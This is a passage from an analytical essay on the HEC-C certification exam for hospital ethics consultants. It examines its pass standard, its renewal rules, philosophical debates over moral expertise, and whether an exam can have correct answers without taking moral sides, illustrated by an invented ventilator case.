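Judges using the Angoff method take the answer key as given. Suppose a question about the ventilator has two possible answers, continuing treatment or stopping it, and a judge thinks that 60 out of 100 minimally competent consultants would choose to stop. The judge writes down 0.60 if the key lists stopping as correct, or 0.40 if it lists continuing. The method produces a pass mark either way, so it can't be used to determine which answer is right.

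This is a smaller problem for a test about antibiotics, because evidence from laboratories and patients can show that an answer is wrong. The ethics examination relies on the earlier checks by expert reviewers and against standard works. A candidate who doubts her result can pay $50 for the testing company to confirm that it scored her answers against the correct key. This would catch a scoring error, but the company would not review whether the answers in the key were right. She also has no right to challenge the pass mark.

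Felicia Cohn, who chaired the Commission, said in the trade article *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* that it had received 225 applications and certified 209 consultants, or 93%. The pass rate may have been higher, because some applicants may not have taken the test. The high rate could reflect either a low standard or unusually well-prepared first candidates. In 2020 Antommaria and colleagues wrote that the Commission wanted to raise the level of achievement that the credential represents and would keep examining the pass mark.

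ASBH currently describes the HEC-C in modest terms on its web page, as endorsing a consultant's knowledge of key concepts and affirming "basic competence". This fits a pass mark based on the minimally competent candidate. O*NET OnLine labels the certification "Advanced", a label it reserves for credentials requiring more than two years of work experience or an earlier certificate from the same body. The 400 hours in the 2021 handbook amount to ten weeks of full-time work, so ASBH's description is the better guide to what a certificate means.

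### Keeping the credential

The certificate lasts five years. To renew it, a consultant must meet the eligibility criteria, pay a fee and complete a renewal process, for which O*NET OnLine lists continuing education and professional development but not re-examination. A consultant can therefore pass the test once and keep the title for a whole career, even if the standard works change and the examination changes with them. Continuing education does not compare every consultant with the same standard, as the examination does, though it may keep their knowledge just as fresh and avoids the retakes that doctors often complain about.

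The 2021 handbook also lists five grounds on which the Commission can deny or revoke a certificate: two kinds of missed deadline, falsified application materials, misrepresentation by a candidate, and misuse of the credential. None of them refers to the quality of a consultant's work. If a certified consultant gave the daughter in the ventilator case bad advice, the hospital could discipline or dismiss him, but none of the five grounds would clearly allow the Commission to revoke his certificate.

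## Could a certificate vouch for someone's moral judgment?

A certificate could vouch for a consultant's knowledge about ethics, meaning the main theories, the law, professional codes and the standard arguments on subjects such as brain death. It could vouch for her skill in analysing a case and justifying an answer. Or it could vouch for ethics expertise, which means knowing better than others what ought to be done.

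In the ventilator case, a consultant with the knowledge can say who may speak for the father and what should guide that person. A consultant with the analytical skill notices that the daughter and the doctors are arguing about two questions at once: how likely he is to wake, and whether he would want to live like this if he didn't. A consultant with ethics expertise would be right about the ventilator more often than the daughter or the doctors.

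A person can have one kind of moral expertise without the others, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as the same. In *The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, Agich (2009) attributes part of the confusion to a failure to distinguish consultants' knowledge from their practical skills and traits. In *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018) call knowledge of theories, guidelines and law the "unproblematic" kind of expertise. They consider the ability to work out and defend the best solution to a case more controversial, but think consultants should have it too. They leave open whether a consultant also needs practical wisdom, the settled virtue of a person who lives well.

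Justifying an answer is hard to separate from being right. If a consultant gives better reasons than other people, it seems she should also be right more often.

### Singer's case for moral experts

The philosopher Peter Singer made roughly this argument in *Moral Experts* (1972). At the time, leading British philosophers denied that their subject gave them any special authority about how to live. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, so philosophers could analyse them but had no professional business making them. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert in anything.

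Singer replied that caring is not enough when values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, should you tell him, or give the money to famine relief? In Singer's view, someone who wants to do right still has to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and guard against their own bias. A person deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how farmers treat animals and whether animals suffer, and must watch for the influence of their own appetite. Because all of this is difficult, someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time can expect to reach "a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone without that knowledge and time.

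This claim is modest and hard to deny, but a soundly based conclusion may still be wrong, because Singer's procedure takes a basic moral position as one of its inputs. Suppose one consultant believes human life is valuable whatever its quality, and another believes it has value only while the person can have experiences. Both could gather the same facts about the man on the ventilator, reason without error or bias, and reach opposite recommendations. Singer's argument shows that people can become more skilled at analysis, but unless better reasoners also tend to start from better premises, it doesn't show that people can acquire ethics expertise.

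In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture that looked back on the earlier paper, Singer (2015) described how reasoning can challenge premises. One of his examples is close to the ventilator case. The traditional doctrine of the sanctity of life holds that all human life has equal worth, whatever its quality. Yet its defenders allow doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness, because they consider the treatment "extraordinary" or its burden "disproportionate". Singer argues that these justifications depend on a judgment about the patient's quality of life, which the doctrine rules out. He acknowledges that someone who accepts this argument could give up the permission to withdraw the respirator instead of the doctrine, so the argument shows that the two beliefs conflict but not which one is false.

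The argument also depends on having time to think, so it applies much better to a salaried ethicist than to a nurse who sees three cases a year between other duties. And it fits poorly with a multiple-choice exam, which records only the answers a candidate chose. Singer points out that philosophers grade essays on practical ethics by looking at the argument, not by whether they agree with the student.

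Few people have gone as far as Singer. *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, an interview study of philosophers who help review research on human subjects, found that they did not consider themselves ethics experts, although their committees had brought them in for their background in ethics. Shea (2024), *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, quotes the philosopher David Adams as saying that almost no one in the literature defends the view that consultants reliably give correct moral answers.

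### Two reasons for doubt

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects four common arguments against moral expertise: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough, and that ordinary people don't follow the experts' advice. His own objection is that modern philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and use. If a theory implied that a doctor could lie to the daughter for fun, most philosophers would conclude that the theory was wrong, relying on a precept that the daughter knows as well as they do.

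People who share the same moral starting points can differ in how well they reason from them, just as two people can know the same rules of arithmetic and differ greatly in what they can calculate. Archard grants that philosophers may have a limited expertise of this kind, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgments. He and Singer therefore disagree less than it first appears, and much of their disagreement is about whether a moral theory can overrule common sense or must fit with it. Singer thinks many ordinary moral beliefs are incoherent and should change.

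Archard also thinks that philosophers should not want other people to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. This objection applies to a certificate even if some consultants do have better judgment. The daughter's task is to speak for her father. If she adopts the consultant's view because he is certified, the decision may not reflect what her father would have wanted.

Iltis and Sheehan (2016), in *Expertise, Ethics Expertise, and Clinical Ethics Consultation*, define an ethics expert as an expert in knowing what ought to be done. They argue that anyone who calls consultants ethics experts must either explain what moral truth is and how people come to know it, or explain how expertise in another subject makes someone better at judging what ought to be done, and by what standard. They accept that consultants may be experts in other things, but doubt that consultants have ethics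 expertise and conclude that nobody should call them ethics experts.

People can identify experts without a theory when they can test the experts' work. They recognised good shipbuilders long before anyone had a theory of buoyancy, because bad ships sank. A school can hire a mathematics teacher without settling what numbers are, because other mathematicians can check a proof. If ethics has no comparable test, identifying experts depends more on a theory, and Iltis and Sheehan's demand looks reasonable rather than excessive.

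Michael Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory, and that experts need this knowledge to advise other people. In *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes disagree and offer their own department in Arkansas as a counterexample. One of its ethicists follows Kant, one thinks that moral reasons depend on the particular case, one is a pragmatist, and one refuses to commit to any approach. Yet they agree on an appropriate recommendation in the vast majority of consultations.

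That is good evidence that consultants can agree without a common theory, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the four work together and use the same textbook principles. Their agreement might come from moral insight or from having learned the same professional norms.

### Weaker kinds of expertise

If ethics expertise is so hard to establish, consultants could claim something less. Rasmussen (2011), in *An Ethics Expertise for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, begins with an argument that she attributes to the field's critics:

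1. Consultation is legitimate only if it offers expertise in moral matters.
2. Such expertise is knowledge of a single moral truth that applies to everyone.
3. It is absurd, false or gravely immoral to claim that professional training gives consultants this knowledge.
4. The field is therefore illegitimate.

Rasmussen rejects the critics' idea of what the expertise is. She distinguishes "moral expertise" from "ethics expertise", a phrase she uses in a much weaker sense than Iltis and Sheehan do. Her expert knows how moral arguments work and what follows from different moral outlooks. The consultant's recommendation depends on the premises the patient or family starts from, which is one reason it should not bind them. If a Jehovah's Witness is unsure which blood products her faith allows, a consultant may be able to explain some of the positions Witnesses take. When he doesn't understand her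 beliefs well enough to go further, he should call in someone who knows more, perhaps a religious leader.

Rasmussen says this kind of expertise can be taught, assessed and certified. She seems right, because a question about what follows from a particular outlook can have a correct answer that candidates of any outlook can learn. An atheist can know what Catholic teaching implies about burdensome treatment. But such a consultant has less to offer when people with different outlooks disagree. If the daughter thinks every life must continue and the doctors think this one should end, a consultant could explain both positions perfectly and still have no view about what the hospital should do.

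*Being sensible about ethics expertise* (2016) looks for a position between these extremes. It calls the claim to moral expertise too ambitious, because there are far too many moral questions that ethicists can't answer. But it rejects the idea that they should only mediate, since society has given them the task of preventing wrongs in medicine. A mediator who helped a family and a doctor agree to ignore a patient's clear refusal of treatment would have settled the dispute without preventing the wrong to the patient.

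Brummett and Salter, in *Taxonomizing Views of Clinical Ethics Expertise* (2019), sorted the views by asking whether clinical ethicists can offer justified recommendations about what should happen in active patient cases. People who answer no hold a "negative" view, and they differ over why ethicists can't do this and what they can offer instead. People who answer yes hold a "positive" view, which Brummett and Salter divide further with four more questions. The answers in this table are examples from the ventilator case.

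| Question | One possible answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the ethicist arrive at the recommendation? | By studying the chart and the arguments | By guiding a discussion between the daughter and the doctors |
| What kind of recommendation is it? | Continue for ten days, then meet again | A range of acceptable plans |
| What justifies it? | It is morally true | It follows accepted professional norms |
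| How does the ethicist communicate it? | As a ruling | As advice that the family can question |

Justification is the most important of these for a certificate. If a recommendation is justified because it follows accepted norms, examiners can test whether a candidate knows those norms, but the advice is then based on consensus. If it is justified because it is morally true, examiners would need some way of knowing the moral truth themselves.

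Answering yes to Brummett and Salter's main question is much easier than showing that consultants have ethics expertise. A justified recommendation can be wrong, just as a careful doctor's reasonable diagnosis can be mistaken. Brummett and Salter also count any claim about what someone should do as an ethical claim, and they acknowledge that this choice affects the result. Few people would say that ethicists can settle disputes such as abortion and euthanasia with authority, but the question of expertise becomes much less troubling if ethical claims also include "the team should check whether the patient can make decisions."

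A published reply, *Moral Normative Force and Clinical Ethics Expertise*, objects to putting these recommendations in one category. Advice to hold a family meeting is practical, and advice to gather more evidence concerns what the team should believe. A nurse manager who knew the hospital's policies could give both. A recommendation to stop resuscitation because it will only harm the patient is a moral one, and the reply treats the ability to make such recommendations as necessary for expertise in clinical ethics. It concludes that the HEC-C may be enough to show competence but is not enough to show expertise, because earning the credential doesn't give a person this ability.

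The line between practical and moral advice is less clear than the reply implies. In the ventilator case, telling the doctors to meet the daughter before they change the treatment is practical advice but also a judgment about what they owe her. Still, the reply is right about a weakness of using a broad definition. A consultant could make justified recommendations all year without having to decide a hard moral question.

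Brummett (2022), in *Burying the basilisk of bioethics*, argues that most of the dispute can end. In his view, some denials of ethics expertise rest on an untenable idea of moral justification, and others come from using phrases such as "moral recommendation" in different senses. He thinks theorists should ask how much expertise ethicists have, and the answer can vary by issue. A consultant might speak firmly about a competent patient's right to refuse surgery and say much less about whether abortion is wrong. But Brummett defines ethics expertise as the ability to give justified moral recommendations. Even if ethicists have this ability, as he argues, they may not be right more often than the people they advise.

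### Who could recognise an expert?

Suppose that some consultants do have ethics expertise. Cholbi argued in 2007, in a paper that Rasmussen quotes, that the people who need them couldn't identify them. Moral experts don't need another expert's advice, and the non-experts who do need it know too little to tell whether it is correct, so they can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. The daughter can notice whether the consultant listened to her and whether he contradicted himself, but she could check his advice about the ventilator only if she already knew what should happen to her father.

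Certification seems to help the daughter because other consultants do the checking for her, but somebody has to choose those consultants. She would be relying on the people who wrote the questions, the Commission that oversees them, and the ASBH board that appointed the Commission. If only a moral expert can recognise another, each of these choices raises the same problem. Rasmussen warns that experts who merely identify each other may favour their friends. She thinks the method might work in a religious community with its own accepted ways of finding authorities, but probably not in a society whose members disagree about morality.

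Watson and Guidry-Grimes reply that medicine has a credentials problem too. They say that most patients can't judge a doctor's reasoning, and that nobody thinks scores on the medical licensing examinations strongly correlate with competence. Doctors become experts slowly, through practice and feedback. Watson and Guidry-Grimes base the rest of their account on the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. A surgeon works in a kind environment because she usually finds out soon whether the operation worked. Policymakers and ethics consultants work in wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading.

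This difference limits the comparison with medicine. Someone who knows nothing about surgery can still count how many of a surgeon's patients survive, so outsiders have some check on the surgeons who certify other surgeons. If the hospital turns off the ventilator, the father's death will not show that the decision was wrong. If the hospital keeps it on and he lies unconscious for another year, that will not show that continuing was wrong, though it may support the doctors' prognosis. Watson and Guidry-Grimes want consultants to regularly collect better feedback from well-placed people on the whole range of their skills. This could reveal that a consultant bullies families or overlooks facts, but they admit it is hard to know whether any feedback reflects a consultant's ability.

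The usefulness of peer certification therefore depends on what the peers certify. It works reasonably well for knowledge, because a lawyer with no stake in bioethics could check the examination's questions on surrogates. It could work fairly well for skill in analysis, since an intelligent outsider can often see that a consultant ignored a relevant fact or gave a reason that didn't support his conclusion. For ethics expertise, it moves the credentials problem from choosing a consultant to choosing the consultant's examiners.

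### What the credential has claimed

When the programme began in 2018, Klugman quoted the Commission's website as saying that the HEC-C endorsed a consultant's knowledge of key concepts and "affirms your expertise, competence, and skillset". The website did not specify what the consultant was an expert in, so a hospital manager could easily have taken it to mean expertise in deciding what is right.

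The Commission's members took a different position in 2020. Antommaria and colleagues wrote that "[c]ertification does not assure expertise for any professional" and is not a sufficient basis for hiring someone. They acknowledged the concern about overstating what the credential means and promised that the Commission would review its marketing. By July 2026, ASBH had replaced "expertise, competence, and skillset" on its web page with "basic competence".

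The objection that ASBH claims to certify superior moral judgment was fair in 2018 but has little force against this wording. According to the page, however, the programme evaluates skills as well as knowledge, and certified consultants demonstrate their ability to analyse ethical questions "to resolve issues and conflicts". A multiple-choice question can test some analysis, for example by asking which fact matters most in a short case, but the question's writer has already picked out the facts and listed the possible answers. In a real consultation, the consultant has to find the problem in a long medical record and several conflicting accounts, then explain her reasoning to people who may be angry or grieving.

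Antommaria and colleagues seemed to accept part of this criticism, since they said the Commission would welcome better ways to assess reasoning, communication and interpersonal skills. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade consistently, but consistent grading doesn't mean they test how someone handles a consultation.

Other people may also read more into the credential than ASBH now claims. In Policywise's *What makes a 'good' clinical ethicist?*, Trevor Bibler of Baylor College of Medicine observed that the programme was usually careful to say it tested knowledge, not the ability to apply it. He supported the programme and planned to take the examination, but he worried that people outside the field would miss this distinction and that an administrator might think the certificate separated good ethicists from inadequate ones. He could imagine a certified ethicist who lacked empathy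 or was authoritarian, and he knew some ethicists who refused to apply even though he considered them experts.

There were early signs that he was right to worry. In the trade article *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*, an ethicist named Horner predicted that hiring officers would assume the certificate showed competence similar to what licensing exams show for nurses or social workers. CU Anschutz's *Ethics Consult Leads at Children's Hospital earn HEC-C Certification* (2020) described certified consultants as having documented their "qualifications, skill, and knowledge" in providing consultations.

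Such misreadings matter because the work often requires judgment that the certificate does not cover. Consultants recommend a single best course of action in almost half of their cases. A doctor who reads such a recommendation in the father's chart may give it extra weight because the consultant who signed it has HEC-C after her name. Antommaria and colleagues said that hospitals should use interviews, references and continuing supervision to assess what the certificate leaves out. A large hospital with several ethicists can do this, but a small hospital whose only consultant is a part-time chaplain may have nobody who feels able to judge her work, and so may rely on the certificate.

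## Can the examination have correct answers without taking a moral side?

The HEC-C examination can have correct answers, but its writers have to take a moral side on some questions. State law can settle which relative may speak for a patient. But a question about which treatments are ethically acceptable needs a standard, and people disagree about what it should be. In ethics facilitation, ASBH's model of consultation, the consultant relies on norms that the field has already settled and leaves the remaining choice to the parties. An examiner could likewise rely on settled norms and leave the remaining choices open.

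### The defence from ethics facilitation

According to the 2024 draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, once a facilitator has the facts and knows what each party values, she explains the ethical concepts that bear on the case, identifies the acceptable options, gives a reason for each, and helps the parties choose. In the ventilator case, she would tell the daughter and the doctors which plans are open to them, but she would not tell the daughter whether her father's life is worth prolonging.

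The facilitator takes her limits from bioethical consensus, the positions on which law, professional codes and the standard bioethics literature largely agree. Shea lists ten examples. One is that a patient who can make decisions may refuse any treatment unless refusing endangers others. Another is that stopping a treatment is ethically no different from never starting it. A third is that doctors need not provide medically futile or inappropriate treatment, even if the family asks for it.

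Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, who were among the main writers of the *Core Competencies*, gave a political justification for this approach. In a passage that Shea quotes, they argue that people in a hospital keep their right to live by their own moral views, even if those views are false. The consultant should therefore usually ask who may decide, and can leave aside which view is true. Aulisio's example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that would save his life. He has the right to refuse even if the doctors think his belief is mistaken, so the consultant doesn't need to judge the belief.

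An examiner can use the same approach by asking what the norms are without asking whether they are true. ASBH gives the correct answer, a rationale and a reference for each question in its practice examination. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still state it correctly in a driving test. Likewise, a candidate who believes patients have a duty to accept life-saving treatment can know that American law and professional codes let them refuse it.

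This defence works for much of the examination, including most questions about consent, confidentiality and surrogates. It works less well for questions about cases where the norms conflict or give no answer.

### Two tasks that need a moral standard

Two of the tasks that ASBH lists under analysis test this defence: identifying a range of ethically acceptable options and offering recommendations.

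A facilitator lets the parties choose within a range of acceptable options, but somebody has to decide which options belong in it. The bioethicist Evan DeRenzo argued in 1994 that consultants should never claim to know the most ethically justifiable solution, because citizens of a pluralistic society disagree about what justifies an action. She thought consultants could still identify the permissible choices. Shea replies that this position defeats itself, since any test of what is permissible also needs moral content. In the ventilator case, the daughter wants treatment to continue indefinitely. If the consultant lists three acceptable plans and leaves hers out, she is unlikely to think him neutral, even though she may choose freely among the three.

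Shea is right that setting the range of acceptable options requires a moral judgment, but some of these judgments are much less controversial than others. Almost everyone would agree that the doctors may not lie to the daughter about the prognosis to get her consent. Examiners who mark that option as unacceptable take a moral side, but nearly all candidates share it. If they also tested whether indefinite ventilation is acceptable, they would have to take a side that many candidates reject.

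Recommendations are easier to test when they concern the process. ASBH's draft describes these as the most common kind and gives examples such as trying to contact a patient's daughter or holding another family meeting in a week. A consultant should also recommend against an unethical plan. She may recommend a single course of action when it is the only justifiable one, but should be careful about doing so when several are acceptable. To test this rule, an examiner must first decide how many of the listed options are acceptable, which raises the difficulty with the range again.

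The right answer can also depend on who owns the hospital. Under the draft, consultants in religious hospitals should follow the relevant doctrine, such as the directives that govern Catholic health care in the United States. So a fair question about a patient who asks for sterilisation would have to specify whether the hospital was Catholic.

### The ventilator case as examination questions

The questions in this table are invented, and none comes from the HEC-C examination.

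| Invented question | What would settle it | Could it fairly appear in a multiple-choice test? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak for the father? | State law | Yes, if the question states the law |
| What should guide the daughter's decision? | The consensus that surrogates follow the patient's known wishes, then his likely wishes, then his interests | Yes |
| What must the doctors do before they stop the ventilator over her objection? | Hospital policy and state law | Yes, if the question states both |
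| The daughter says nobody has explained the prognosis. What should the consultant arrange? | Professional standards for running a consultation | Yes |
| Is it wrong to keep the father on the ventilator? | A judgment about the value of life without awareness and the purpose of medicine | No |

The second question has moral content, but the agreement behind it is wide enough for a test. The third could look like this:

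*A hospital allows doctors to stop life support over a surrogate's objection only after a second medical opinion and then a review by the ethics committee. A second doctor has agreed with the team. What does the policy require next?*

- A. A court order
- B. A review by the ethics committee
- C. The surrogate's consent
- D. A transfer to another hospital

The answer is B, and a candidate who thinks the policy is cruel can choose it as easily as one who approves of it. The invented question also shows a drawback of this kind of fairness. Because policies differ, the question has to state the rule, so it tests little more than careful reading. A harder version could hide the second opinion in a long case history, or include an opinion from a doctor who was already on the team.

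The last question in the table might look like this:

*The ethics committee has finished its review. The daughter still believes that her father's life is worth prolonging. The doctors still believe that ventilation cannot benefit him. What is the right thing to do?*

- A. Continue ventilation for as long as the daughter wishes
- B. Stop ventilation after giving the family time to say goodbye

The daughter could argue that life is good in itself and that the ventilator is little burden to a man who is probably aware of nothing. She could add that "almost no chance" of recovery is still some chance, and that stopping is irreversible. The doctors could argue that medicine should restore or preserve something the patient can experience, and that they should not have to continue a treatment they believe does him no good. A more certain prognosis would not necessarily end the dispute, because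 two people who are certain he will never wake can still disagree about whether to continue.

The case would be much easier if the father had told his daughter that he never wanted to live on a machine. Under the consensus, she should accept his wishes, and she and the doctors would have little left to argue about. The case would be harder if he had told her that he wanted every possible day of life, because the norm that surrogates should follow the patient's wishes would support continuing treatment, while the norm that doctors need not provide inappropriate treatment would support letting them stop.

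A facilitator might try to avoid the moral question by asking who should decide. ASBH's *Code of Ethics* describes identifying and supporting the appropriate decision maker as part of the consultant's job, and the draft suggests the same approach when the parties cannot agree.

Who should decide about the ventilator depends on how the dispute is described. If it is about what the father would have valued, the daughter should decide, and if it is about what is medically indicated, the doctors should. The ventilator does move air in and out of his lungs, but the doctors consider it inappropriate because of the kind of life it sustains. Anyone who calls this a medical question has already accepted much of the doctors' view about what treatment is for, so asking who decides does not avoid the moral question.

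ASBH leans towards the doctors here. In a footnote to the draft, it treats as well established that surrogates cannot demand treatment that is not "deemed medically indicated or appropriate". An examiner could cite that footnote to justify an answer, but that answer would still favour one side of a dispute that Shea counts among the most heated in health care.

The examiner could instead ask whether the hospital's policy now permits the doctors to stop. That question has a correct answer, but it doesn't test whether the candidate can judge if stopping is right. Shea describes a similar case, in which a hospital's futility policy lets a doctor withdraw life support from a permanently unconscious patient against the family's wishes. The policy ends the dispute without settling whether life without awareness benefits the patient.

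### Can anyone justify the consensus?

The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. raised a more basic objection in a 2009 article on credentialing consultants and in other works. He argued that no one can rationally justify a secular moral consensus to people who do not already share its premises.

Many philosophers justify moral views by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A doctor who accepted Singer's argument about the sanctity of life, for example, would have to give up either that doctrine or the belief that withdrawing a ventilator is permissible. Engelhardt objected that several moral theories can pass this test. The daughter and the doctor could each reach coherent beliefs and still disagree about the ventilator, because they began from different premises that neither could prove.

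Engelhardt thought that people could know moral truths but could not prove them to others by argument alone. He proposed a minimal ethics for dealings between people with different moral outlooks, in which nobody may do anything to others without their permission. People who share a tradition could develop a fuller ethics of their own. As Frush and Curlin describe this idea, a Catholic patient would do best with a Catholic doctor and a Catholic consultant. On this view, examiners could test law and hospital policy in a national examination, but they could not claim to test a shared secular morality.

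The bioethicist Abram Brummett gives the fullest reply in *Affirming the Existence and Legitimacy of Secular Bioethical Consensus* (2023). He accepts that people ultimately presume their basic moral premises rather than prove them, but argues that reason still limits what the consensus can contain. Its principles have to fit with one another, with considered judgments about cases, and with what people know about science and society. People also do not have to agree on why a principle matters. A Catholic and an atheist could both give great weight to confidentiality, the Catholic because of religious duty and the atheist because patients will not talk to doctors they distrust.

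Brummett also argues that Engelhardt's alternative would overturn many laws and policies that protect patients, such as those that limit parents' power to refuse life-saving treatment for a child on religious grounds. An ethics of permission would help little with the ventilator case, because the father can neither give permission nor refuse it, and the daughter and the doctors disagree about who may decide for him.

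This reply is enough to defend having an examination. Engelhardt sets a standard of proof that no moral view meets, and hospitals cannot wait for such a proof before deciding how to treat unconscious patients. It is reasonable to expect a consultant to know norms that people have reasoned about and that most hospitals follow. But the reply does not show that every norm in the consensus is correct, and Brummett does not claim that the consensus rests only on principles everyone shares. He thinks the field could form its consensus through a more systematic and inclusive process.

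Even people who defend the consensus deny that it is neutral. Brummett and Eberl, in *The many metaphysical commitments*, argue that points of secular consensus depend on claims about the nature of things as well as on moral principles. An example appears to be the norm that allows surgeons to take organs from a patient whose brain has stopped working while machines keep his heart beating. That norm assumes a view about what death is. *Clinical Ethics Consultation and the Myth of Secular Space*, from CBHD, a religious bioethics centre, makes a related criticism that supposedly value-neutral consultation brings in a competing worldview with its own quasi-religious values. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether consultants may rely on a consensus that isn't neutral.

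### Convention and moral truth

Shea objects that consultants who follow the consensus replace morality with convention. A doctor, patient or relative who asks for a consultation to find out what is right may instead be told what the profession accepts. If the accepted norm is also morally correct, he thinks this is a coincidence, because consultants recommend it because it is accepted. He quotes the philosopher David Adams, who says such a consultant is an expert in what people say is moral and not in reasoning about what is moral.

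"Coincidence" is too strong. According to the 2011 *Core Competencies*, the standard that doctors should tell patients about errors that seriously harmed them was relatively new. People had moral reasons for adopting it, since a patient who does not know about an error cannot protect herself or seek redress. If people revise the consensus for reasons like these, as Brummett thinks they should, its norms have some connection with moral truth. The connection is imperfect, though, and professional convenience or fear of lawsuits may also have shaped some norms.

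Shea's objection is stronger against the examination than against consultation. At the bedside, a consultant can state the accepted norm and then explain why the daughter might reasonably reject it. A candidate taking a multiple-choice test can only pick an answer, and gets no credit for noticing a real flaw in a norm. Passing can therefore show that a consultant knows the prevailing norms, but it is weak evidence that she would recognise a bad one.

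Shea wants consultants and hospitals to disclose what kind of ethics they practise. Brummett could accept this, since his defence does not depend on hiding where recommendations come from. If the daughter knew that the hospital's futility policy reflected a professional convention, she might be more willing to challenge it. The Commission could similarly state on its certificate that the certificate covers knowledge of prevailing professional norms.

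### What consultants are for, and whose values they bring

Jeffrey Bishop, Joseph Fanning and Mark Bliton called their 2009 article on the goals of consultation a "dissensus report" and objected that the field shares no goals. Later writers have continued to disagree about the goals. ASBH describes the general goal as improving care by identifying, analysing and resolving ethical questions. Aulisio stresses resolving conflicts about values peacefully. Gasparetto and colleagues think the consultant's main responsibility is to protect the patient's good.

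These goals can lead to different judgments about the same meeting. Suppose the daughter, tired after three hours of discussion, agrees to stop the ventilator although she still thinks her father would have wanted to stay on it. The meeting has resolved the conflict, but it may not have served him. If an examination question asked whether the consultant had succeeded, the answer would depend on which goal the examiner meant.

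Brummett suggests that much of this disagreement is only apparent. He compares the theorists to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, since they may be describing different aspects of the same facilitation approach. This explanation is plausible for writers who stress mediation and writers who stress analysis, because a good consultant does both, but it doesn't account for those who want consultants to pursue a different goal.

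The bioethicist Autumn Fiester worries that consultants will impose their own values on patients and families. She has proposed teaching consultants with an inventory of the positions people take on an issue, which would remind them that their own position is one of several. An examination with one correct answer to each question could instead encourage them to see a single position as correct. A newly certified consultant might remember the examination's answer about inappropriate treatment and regard the daughter's view as an error.

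Brummett's approach offers some protection, because a consultant who must base her recommendations on published norms has less room to act on her own convictions. It replaces her values with the profession's, which more people have examined and the daughter can look up. But a family that rejects those values may find a norm backed by professional consensus harder to resist than one person's opinion.

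### The advice that consultants withhold

Fiester fears that consultants will say too much about their own moral views. Frush and Curlin argue, by contrast, that consultants learn to manage procedures and keep their moral judgment to themselves, when they should give patients and clinicians directive advice aimed at the patient's health. They think nobody can set aside their moral convictions at work, so consultants should state theirs openly, present the other side fairly, and admit that reasonable people may disagree.

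They also report the bioethicist Andrea Thornton's criticism that the examination's multiple-choice questions reduce ethical concepts to superficial substitutes. She argues that a candidate who lacks the truthfulness the work requires could pass by memorising facts. Brummett's defence does not answer this criticism, because it concerns what justifies a recommendation and not the character of the person who gives it.

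Frush and Curlin exaggerate how much advice consultants withhold. ASBH says in its draft that specific recommendations are often helpful and appropriate, and Fox found in a national survey that consultants often recommend a single course of action. Brummett likewise thinks that consultants can give justified moral recommendations when they base them on consensus. The facilitation model discourages a consultant from pressing her own preference when several options are acceptable. This rule was looser in the 1998 edition of the *Core Competencies*, which, according to Gasparetto and colleagues, let a consultant share her moral judgment in such a case if she justified it and made clear that it was her own.

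A consultant who followed the older rule might help the daughter more than one who only lists options. The consultant could say that she agrees with the doctors, explain why, and add that many thoughtful people would not. But the daughter might find this hard to tell from pressure by the hospital that pays the consultant. ASBH's draft warns of a fine line between educating someone and influencing them unduly.

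Making health the goal would not give the examination a clearer answer about the ventilator. Frush and Curlin adopt the physician Leon Kass's definition of health as "the well-working of the organism as a whole". One consultant might conclude that the ventilator no longer serves the father's health, because it cannot make his body work well as a whole again. Another might want to continue, because it preserves what health he has left. Frush and Curlin accept that doctors can pursue health in a diminished form near the end of life, and that reasonable people disagree about how far to pursue it. An examiner who adopted their goal would still have to leave the question out or take a side.

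### Where the defence from consensus stops

Brummett's defence works only where a consensus exists. The bioethicist Janet Malek, who also wants consultants to base their recommendations on consensus, acknowledges that some areas of practice have none. According to Brummett, she thinks consultants should then reason carefully from accepted moral principles. A consultant can do that in a written recommendation, where others can read the reasons and object to them. In a multiple-choice test, two candidates could reason equally well from the same principles and choose different answers. Vetting the questions probably removes many such cases, which makes the test fairer but leaves the hardest part of the job largely untested.

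The answer key draws on core references that Brummett and Watson describe as "unwieldy, repetitive, and sometimes inconsistent" on important issues. They propose a short, nationally endorsed statement of bioethical consensus, partly inspired by the Catholic directives. Candidates and critics could then see exactly which positions the examiners treated as settled. The examination would still have moral content, and whoever wrote the statement would have to decide openly whether to include a question such as indefinite ventilation.

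The consensus also changes, and a dissenter may be right for years before it does. If the examination had existed before the standard on medical errors changed, a candidate who insisted on telling the patient about an error might have lost a mark. Brummett values dissenting voices in bioethics, and the field needs them to improve its consensus. The examination gives candidates no way to contribute to that improvement and gives them a reason to learn the existing norms instead of questioning them.

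Candidates from dissenting traditions face the most direct conflict. Shea describes a doctor who believes her patient has a moral duty to accept a life-sustaining treatment and is wrong to refuse it in order to die. If she became a consultant, ASBH's code would allow her to refer some cases that troubled her to a colleague. Gasparetto and colleagues explain that when no colleague is available, the code gives professional integrity priority over personal integrity. She can't refer an examination question to a colleague, so if one asks whether the patient's refusal is ethically acceptable, she has to choose an answer she believes is false or lose the mark.

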